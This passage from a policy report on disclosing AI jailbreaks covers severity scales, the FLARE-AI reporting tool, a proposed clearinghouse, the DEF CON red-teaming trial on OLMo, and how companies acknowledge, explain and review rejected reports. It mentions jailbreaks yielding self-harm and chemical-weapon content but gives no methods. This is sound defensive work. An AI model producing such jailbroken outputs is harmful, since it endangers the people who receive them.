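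The last question could disadvantage reporters who cooperate. A jailbreak that is already public gets the full score for discoverability, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can get zero. This makes sense as a measure of current risk, but if a company uses the total to decide what to fix first, the reporter who kept quiet may wait longer for a fix than someone who posts the same jailbreak on X. When setting repair deadlines, companies could prevent this by scoring a confidential jailbreak as if it were about to leak.

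In late 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, released its own Jailbreak Rating Framework. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the framework scores four similar components from zero to three and is meant to work across companies. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on version 1.0 in the meantime.

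A common scale could stop two developers from grading the same jailbreak very differently. However, both scales deal with cyberattacks, so they would not have helped Schoene and Canca, who reported failures involving suicide and self-harm, or Barton-Cooper, whose evidence concerned a chemical weapon. Each company would also still do its own scoring, unless the Forum's members agree to let someone else do it.

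### FLARE-AI: one report to several recipients

FLARE-AI, which Longpre and colleagues released in July 2026, addresses a more practical problem. Someone who finds a flaw in several developers' models currently has to find each company's form and enter much the same information in each. Of the 12 reporting systems compared, eight had some process for coordinating with other organisations and nine had a route to publication. Experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and CERT/CC, advised on FLARE-AI's design.

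A reporter first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the tool stops the normal submission and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. The other two answers determine which questions come next. The form has at least six required fields and up to about 30 in total, so a reporter can be brief or thorough.

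FLARE-AI then produces a report in a standard format that other organisations' software can read. It suggests developers, coordinators and incident databases that may need to know, based on the models the reporter has named. The reporter chooses among them, and FLARE-AI sends the report through a direct connection or an official email address. Reporters who prefer to handle this themselves can download the file instead. By default, the tool doesn't store reports, which avoids creating a collection of unfixed flaws for attackers to steal.

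The main advantage of FLARE-AI for a reporter whom one company has ignored is that it can send the same report to others at the same time. If CERT/CC is among them, a coordinator already has the details when the company fails to reply. Companies may also take a report more seriously if they know that a competitor has it, although nobody has tested this. FLARE-AI is designed to let recipients send status updates back to the reporter, but a company has to connect its own systems to use this feature. FLARE-AI can deliver a report to xAI's mailbox, for example, but it can't ensure that anyone there opens it.

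Little is known about how people use the tool. Security researchers tested early prototypes by filing reports on real flaws they had already found, and their feedback led to clearer terms and more "unknown" options. Longpre and colleagues leave its effects on reporting rates, triage and coordination as questions for future research. They say several organisations have committed to connecting to it, and people from CERT/CC and Google are among the authors. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the project a concrete first step, but note that it depends on developers choosing to take part.

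### A clearinghouse and other independent judges

FLARE-AI delivers reports but has no staff to judge them. Longpre and Appel proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center in March 2025 to pass reports to everyone affected, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave have proposed a more ambitious version. Their clearinghouse would accept jailbreaks all year, check who the submitters are, and apply the narrower NDA. It would grade each jailbreak on a standard scale, and outside specialists would verify answers that seem dangerous. It would then notify all affected developers and the relevant governments at the same time, under a limited embargo.

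After the embargo, the clearinghouse would help the submitter publish with credit and would pay them from a fund supported by the developers. It would also publish statistics on how common and severe jailbreaks are and how long each model's developer takes to fix them.

The clearinghouse's specialists and statistics matter most for a dangerous jailbreak. In the earlier example, the announcement was strong enough only once an independent expert had confirmed it, and the clearinghouse would provide that confirmation routinely. It could also record, without describing the method, that a developer had left a critical jailbreak open for 90 days. Ignoring a report would then damage a company's reputation without anyone having to publish anything dangerous.

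A clearinghouse that holds working jailbreaks for many models would be an attractive target for thieves, a risk that Longpre and colleagues warn of for any central store of flaws. Checking submitters' identities would keep out some malicious people, but also some who want to stay anonymous because they fear a ban or a lawsuit. If developers pay for the bounties, they might pressure the clearinghouse to grade leniently. Funding from governments or a fixed levy would reduce that problem. The clearinghouse could also become overloaded and start ignoring reports itself, so it would need its own published response times.

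A small trial of independent review of flaw reports took place at the hacking conference DEF CON in August 2024. Participants looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. They received documents explaining the model's purpose and what was in scope, and had to support their reports with statistics rather than a single odd answer. Longpre and colleagues say that an independent panel settled disputes and that the event showed this kind of testing can work on a large scale.

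*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024), written by people who ran the event, describes 495 participants and a panel from OLMo's own safety programme that judged reports and awarded the bounties. Both descriptions could be right if the independent panel stepped in only when a participant disagreed. Either way, the Allen Institute had volunteered, and a developer that sends people to a conference to judge reports is unlikely to ignore them. The event is therefore better evidence that outsiders can produce reports worth judging than that a reluctant company would accept an outsider's ruling.

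In 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute published *From bugs to bypasses*, a post on adapting software vulnerability disclosure to AI safeguards. They welcomed bounties for finding ways around safeguards, but cautioned that sorting the reports takes extra work and that developers need good basic security first. The post is advice, so a reporter can cite it to a company but can't enforce it.

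The table shows what each arrangement would offer someone whose report a company has ignored.

| Arrangement | What the ignored reporter gains | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline and coordinator | Publication and credit on a known date | The coordinator |
| Narrower NDA | Freedom to describe a refusal and warn other developers | Each developer with a private bounty |
| Shared severity scale | Published criteria to argue from | Developers, who still do the scoring |
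| FLARE-AI | Other recipients who already have the report | Recipients, who have to read it |
| Clearinghouse | An independent grade, and pressure without dangerous publication | Developers, specialists, governments and a funder |
| Independent panel | A ruling from someone other than the company | The developer, in advance |
| UK advice | A government document to cite | Developers, if they choose to follow it |

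A researcher can set a deadline and use a coordinator without the company's permission, but these measures work best for flaws that are reasonably safe to publish. The clearinghouse would help more with dangerous jailbreaks, but it needs cooperation from some of the companies that now ignore reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that developers begin by promising to join a shared severity framework if their competitors do. That would reassure a company that fears looking worse than its rivals if it alone admits to jailbreaks. A company that benefits from having no record of jailbreaks would probably join only if a government or its large customers required it.

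## Acknowledgement, reasons, appeals and support for reporters

A company can make reporting less painful without a new law, deadline or clearinghouse by having a person answer promptly, explaining its refusals, having someone else review them, and supporting reporters under strain. The best experiments on these practices took place on Stack Overflow and Wikipedia, where the rejected work was a question or an edit, so they are only a rough guide to how someone would react when a company rejects a jailbreak report.

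### A reply from a person

At one German manufacturer in the study by Rivera Pérez and colleagues, staff write every acknowledgement by hand. The manufacturer's product security lead said that people who email a company often expect the message to vanish into "a black hole". A manual reply, typos included, shows them that somebody is there. If the report lacks detail, the person who replied asks for more.

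The manufacturer receives about 50 outside reports a year, or about one a week, so replying to each one would take almost no time. The Spanish financial company that gets 2,000 a year would need about 167 hours a year at five minutes per reply, roughly a month of one person's work.

A useful acknowledgement would also tell the reporter when to expect an update and, as Moura asked on APNIC's blog, when to expect a fix. Akgul and colleagues recommend more staff as the best remedy for slow replies, and frequent status updates as a cheaper one.

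The evidence that a human acknowledgement helps reporters is mostly indirect. It consists of bug hunters' complaints about silence and the laboratory finding that exclusion hurts less when the people responsible acknowledge it. Reviewers may also underestimate the problem, because a conversation that stops leaves them with one less task. Bug hunters ranked poor responsiveness as their greatest challenge, while the maintainers surveyed by Ayala and colleagues ranked a lack of communication with hunters as their smallest.

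### Promised and actual response times

OpenAI and Anthropic's three-day target for acknowledging reports covers only security vulnerabilities. It doesn't apply to warnings like Schoene and Canca's about self-harm, so a company can meet its target and still never answer someone who reports a dangerous failure. Anthropic refused Rehberger's October report in an hour, and Barton-Cooper waited ten months for xAI, but these individual cases don't show how quickly either company usually answers.

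Bounty platforms publish some measures of how responsive each programme is, but an average response time can leave out reports that were never answered. A company that answers 80 of 100 reports after one day and never answers the other 20 has an average response time of one day if it counts only the reports it answered. The share of reporters who got a reply from a person within a week, and the share still waiting for a decision after 90 days, would be more informative. A company should also count reversed decisions, since otherwise closing a report hastily, as happened with Rehberger's, improves its figures.

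### Reasons for a refusal

Controlled studies generally find that people react better to bad news when they are given an explanation. In *To Justify or Excuse?* (2003), a meta-analysis of 54 samples, Shaw, Wild and Colquitt found that people who received an explanation judged decisions to be fairer and responded more cooperatively, especially after unfavourable outcomes. Excuses, which attribute a decision to circumstances, worked better than justifications, which defend it. But an AI company can't rely much on excuses when it rejects a report as out of scope, because it wrote the scope rules itself.

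*Rejecting and Retaining New Contributors in Open Knowledge Collaboration* (Aaltonen and Wattal, 2020) found that the wording of a rejection affected whether newcomers to the programming site Stack Overflow contributed again. The study used a regression discontinuity design, comparing users on either side of a change in the site's rejection notices and assuming that the two groups were otherwise alike.

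Temple University's *If at first you don’t succeed, try, try again* (2025) reports on a later paper by the same researchers, in which better explanations raised retention by about 21.7 percentage points. If 30% of rejected newcomers would otherwise have returned, about 52% would with better explanations. According to the article, the researchers showed sample rejections to potential users, which would be weaker evidence than a change on the live site. Stack Overflow users can also fix a rejected question in minutes, and they want the answer for themselves. Someone who has spent weeks on a jailbreak has lost more, and may be unable to fix the report if the company excludes jailbreaks altogether.

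Friendly wording seems to matter less than useful content. In *Defense Mechanism or Socialization Tactic*, Geiger, Halfaker and colleagues (2012) randomly varied the message Wikipedia users received when somebody undid their edit. The standard message was impersonal and gave instructions on what to do next, such as practising on a test page. One alternative kept the instructions but named the person who had undone the edit and invited questions. The other was equally personal but had no instructions.

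Of 4,512 recipients, 2,451 read the message within a month. Registered users who read the personal message without instructions were more likely to contact the person who had undone their edit, but unregistered users were barely more likely to. This message improved short-term retention only among people who had never received a message before. The personal message with instructions reduced retention compared with the standard one. Geiger and colleagues describe the personal messages as much more successful overall, which is generous given these results. The instructions also had little effect, since only 16 people went on to use the test page.

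Explanations may not have to come from a person. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (2019; abstract reproduced in *Transparency in moderation really matters*) examined 32 million posts on the discussion site Reddit. Users who received an explanation for a removal had fewer posts removed later, and explanations from human moderators had no clear advantage over those from bots. Research on about 10,000 Reddit users, described by the UF Warrington College of Business, also found that people broke fewer rules after a removal, especially if they got an explanation. Moderators may have chosen to give explanations to the more promising users, so neither result is as strong as one from an experiment. But a company could reasonably automate the standard part of a refusal and have a reviewer add a sentence about the particular report.

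Explanations can also influence people who only read them. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2023) followed two Reddit communities for 13 months and found that users who saw explanations of why other people's posts were removed later posted more than similar users who had not. Bug hunters already read published reports to judge how a programme treats people, according to Akgul and colleagues. If a company published some of its refusals and the reasons for them, with the reporters' consent, people who had never sent it a report would have a better idea of what to expect.

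Explaining why a report was rejected takes time, and a dispute may require a phone call. One security analyst told Rivera Pérez and colleagues that his organisation calls researchers to explain why it doesn't consider something a vulnerability. For weapons jailbreaks, an explanation can also be dangerous, because telling someone exactly why a model's answer would not produce a working weapon helps them correct it. The company can still name the criterion that the report failed, such as sufficient detail, without saying which detail was missing.

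### What hospitals and aviation add

Hospitals ask staff to report errors and near misses, but many staff believe nothing happens afterwards. Evans, Berry and colleagues surveyed 186 doctors and 587 nurses in South Australia for *Attitudes and Barriers to Incident Reporting* (2006). Lack of feedback was the barrier both groups named most often, and 58% of doctors and 62% of nurses agreed that it discouraged them from reporting.

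A later trial in the same state, *Evaluation of an Intervention Aimed at Improving Voluntary Incident Reporting in Hospitals* (2007), compared units that received a package of changes with units that did not. The package included training, a simpler form, more ways to report and better feedback. Inpatient units that received it gained about 60 reports per 10,000 days of patient care relative to the others. Because the changes were introduced together, the trial doesn't show how much of the gain was due to feedback. Hospital staff can also see whether a ward changes its practice, while an outsider usually can't see what an AI company has done.

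The US Aviation Safety Reporting System is in one respect closer to AI reporting, because pilots who use it often describe their own mistakes, much as people who report a jailbreak admit to breaking the terms of service. NASA has run the system since 1976 for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can fine pilots or suspend their licences. NASA removes names before it shares anything, and returns the identifying part of the form to the reporter as a dated receipt.

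That receipt can help a pilot avoid a penalty. If a pilot unintentionally broke a rule and reported it within ten days, the FAA will generally not impose one, although it may still record the violation. Accidents, crimes and deliberate violations don't qualify. NASA's analysts sometimes phone reporters for details, and a monthly newsletter shares lessons from the reports. But most reporters never get a personal account of what changed.

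NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System grew from about 5,000 reports a year in its early days to around 100,000 before the pandemic. Protection for reporters doesn't account for all of that growth, because air traffic also grew, online forms made reporting easier, and airlines began to forward reports from their own schemes. Still, the volume of reports shows that many people will report without an individual reply if they get a receipt, protection and visible signs that someone reads the reports. An AI company that can't answer every jailbreak report at length could offer the same. NASA's independence from the FAA would be harder to copy, because at an AI company the same organisation receives the report, judges it and can ban the reporter.

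### An appeal to a second reviewer

An appeal lets a reporter dispute a refusal without going public. The reporter explains what the first reviewer misunderstood, someone not involved in that decision reads the whole file, and the company replies by a set date. Rehberger had to publish his finding before Anthropic reconsidered. A second reviewer might have caught the mistake before he went public.

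Being heard can make a decision seem fairer, even when it cannot change the decision. In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), Lind, Kanfer and Earley had 179 students work towards goals that an experimenter set. Students who could give their opinion before the goals were set rated the procedure as fairest. Those who could speak only after the decision was final still rated it as fairer than those who could not speak at all. The result supports offering appeals, but it also shows how a company could misuse them, since an appeal that never changes anything might satisfy people for a while.

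Bug bounty platforms already do something similar when their staff mediate between hunters and companies. Of the hunters Akgul and colleagues interviewed, five viewed mediation positively and eight negatively. It helped when a manager had not understood a technical point. But the platform generally can't overrule the company, and four hunters thought it favoured companies because companies pay for the service. One hunter who had asked for mediation called it "the biggest joke" after getting a reply every two weeks and seeing no sign of progress.

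Akgul and colleagues suggest that platforms regularly publish figures on how disputes end. AI companies could do this for their own appeals, and readers would be right to be suspicious if none ever succeeded. The time needed to review appeals depends on how many people make them. If 5% of the Spanish company's 1,900 invalid reports led to appeals, and each took an hour, the second reviewer would need 95 hours a year. Allowing only one appeal per report would prevent endless arguments.

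### Support for the reporter

Reporters under strain can often get help most easily from colleagues, because colleagues can check a finding, share the work of contacting companies and notice when somebody needs a break. Several of the bug hunters Akgul et al. interviewed valued the company of other hunters, and three took breaks when hunting became too stressful.

A coordinator can take over much of the correspondence. On APNIC's blog, Moura suggests using a coordinator or reporting anonymously for researchers who find exposure stressful. Outside organisations offer more specialised help, but several of the best known serve employees.

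| Organisation | What it offers | Open to external researchers? |
|---|---|---|
| Security Research Legal Defense Fund | Money for lawyers in selected cases | Yes, for good-faith security research |
| Electronic Frontier Foundation, Coders' Rights Project | Legal information and some direct help | Yes |
| Mental Health Hackers | Education and peer support at security events | Yes |
| The Signals Network | Legal, psychological and practical help for whistleblowers | Mainly insiders |
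| AI Whistleblower Initiative | Advice for people inside AI companies | Mainly insiders |
| Protect (UK) | A confidential advice line | Mainly workers |

External researchers have better support for legal trouble than for distress. The legal help focuses on security, so someone who reports that a chatbot encourages eating disorders may not qualify. A researcher in severe distress needs a doctor, a therapist or a crisis line, and peer support at a conference cannot replace these. A university or employer may provide counselling, but someone who tests chatbots independently has to find and pay for it.

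Some hospitals offer their own staff more support. At Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore, trained colleagues answer calls from staff after distressing events with patients. An AI company would struggle to offer this to everyone who emails a report, but it could offer counselling to the few people it invites into a private bounty programme, who read harmful answers on its behalf. It could also state in the non-disclosure agreement that participants may talk to a therapist, doctor or lawyer. This would cost nothing and remove a worry that could stop someone from seeking help.

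### Overload, filters and newcomers

The main objection to these measures is that triage staff already have too much to read, and that a personal reply rewards people who send worthless reports. The maintainers Ayala and colleagues surveyed named pressure to review reports as one of their worst problems, along with bug hunters who care mainly about money or public credit. Curl's experience shows that a follow-up question can just produce another page of chatbot text.

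The evidence tends to suggest that kinder replies do not encourage bad work. Geiger and colleagues expected people who got a personal message to be more likely to offend again, but found no such effect. The Reddit studies found that explanations were associated with better posts. But these users wrote their own material and earned nothing from it, whereas someone who sends machine-written reports to many bounty programmes may never read the reply. One organisation interviewed by Rivera Pérez and colleagues has learned to end unproductive conversations early, which seems a sensible limit.

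Companies can reduce the load with filters, reputation scores or caps on submissions. Ayala and colleagues found that maintainers wanted more information about hunters' reputations. But people usually earn a reputation by having reports accepted, and nine of the hunters interviewed by Akgul and colleagues said companies don't take people without one seriously. The problem is worse in AI safety, because a psychologist or biologist may have an important finding but no history on a bounty platform.

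In a made-up example of the trade-off, a company receives 1,000 reports a year and needs an hour to assess each one fully. Established researchers send 200, of which 100 are valid. Newcomers send 800, of which 40 are valid. A six-minute check of each report from a newcomer would remove 90% of the invalid ones and, by mistake, 10% of the valid ones.

| Policy | Hours of work | Valid reports found | Valid newcomer reports lost |
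|---|---|---|---|
| Assess everything fully | 1,000 | 140 | 0 |
| Accept only established researchers | 200 | 100 | 40 |
| Check newcomers' reports first | 392 | 136 | 4 |

The quick check saves most of the review time and loses few good reports. It would also leave time to explain rejections, since spending three minutes on each of the 688 rejected reports would take about 34 hours. The four newcomers it wrongly rejected could then appeal. Real checks may be slower, because machine-written reports can look convincing. For a jailbreak, software could run the submitted prompt several times before anyone reads the report, although an expert might still need to judge whether the answers are dangerous.

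Some sites have tried helping newcomers before or during review. *We Don't Do That Here* describes a month-long trial in which Stack Overflow sent beginners to a help room, where experienced users commented on their draft questions. Mentored questions scored 50% higher on average than others. *NICE* tested a new interface for undoing Wikipedia edits with 487 contributors whose work was undone. It found that small changes, such as telling reviewers that a contributor was new, could help considerably.

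An AI company could copy both ideas by letting people ask whether a finding is in scope before they write it up, and by marking first reports so that reviewers reply more carefully. Mentoring also takes time, but experienced outside researchers could do it. A beginner who learns early that a finding is out of scope loses an afternoon instead of several weeks.
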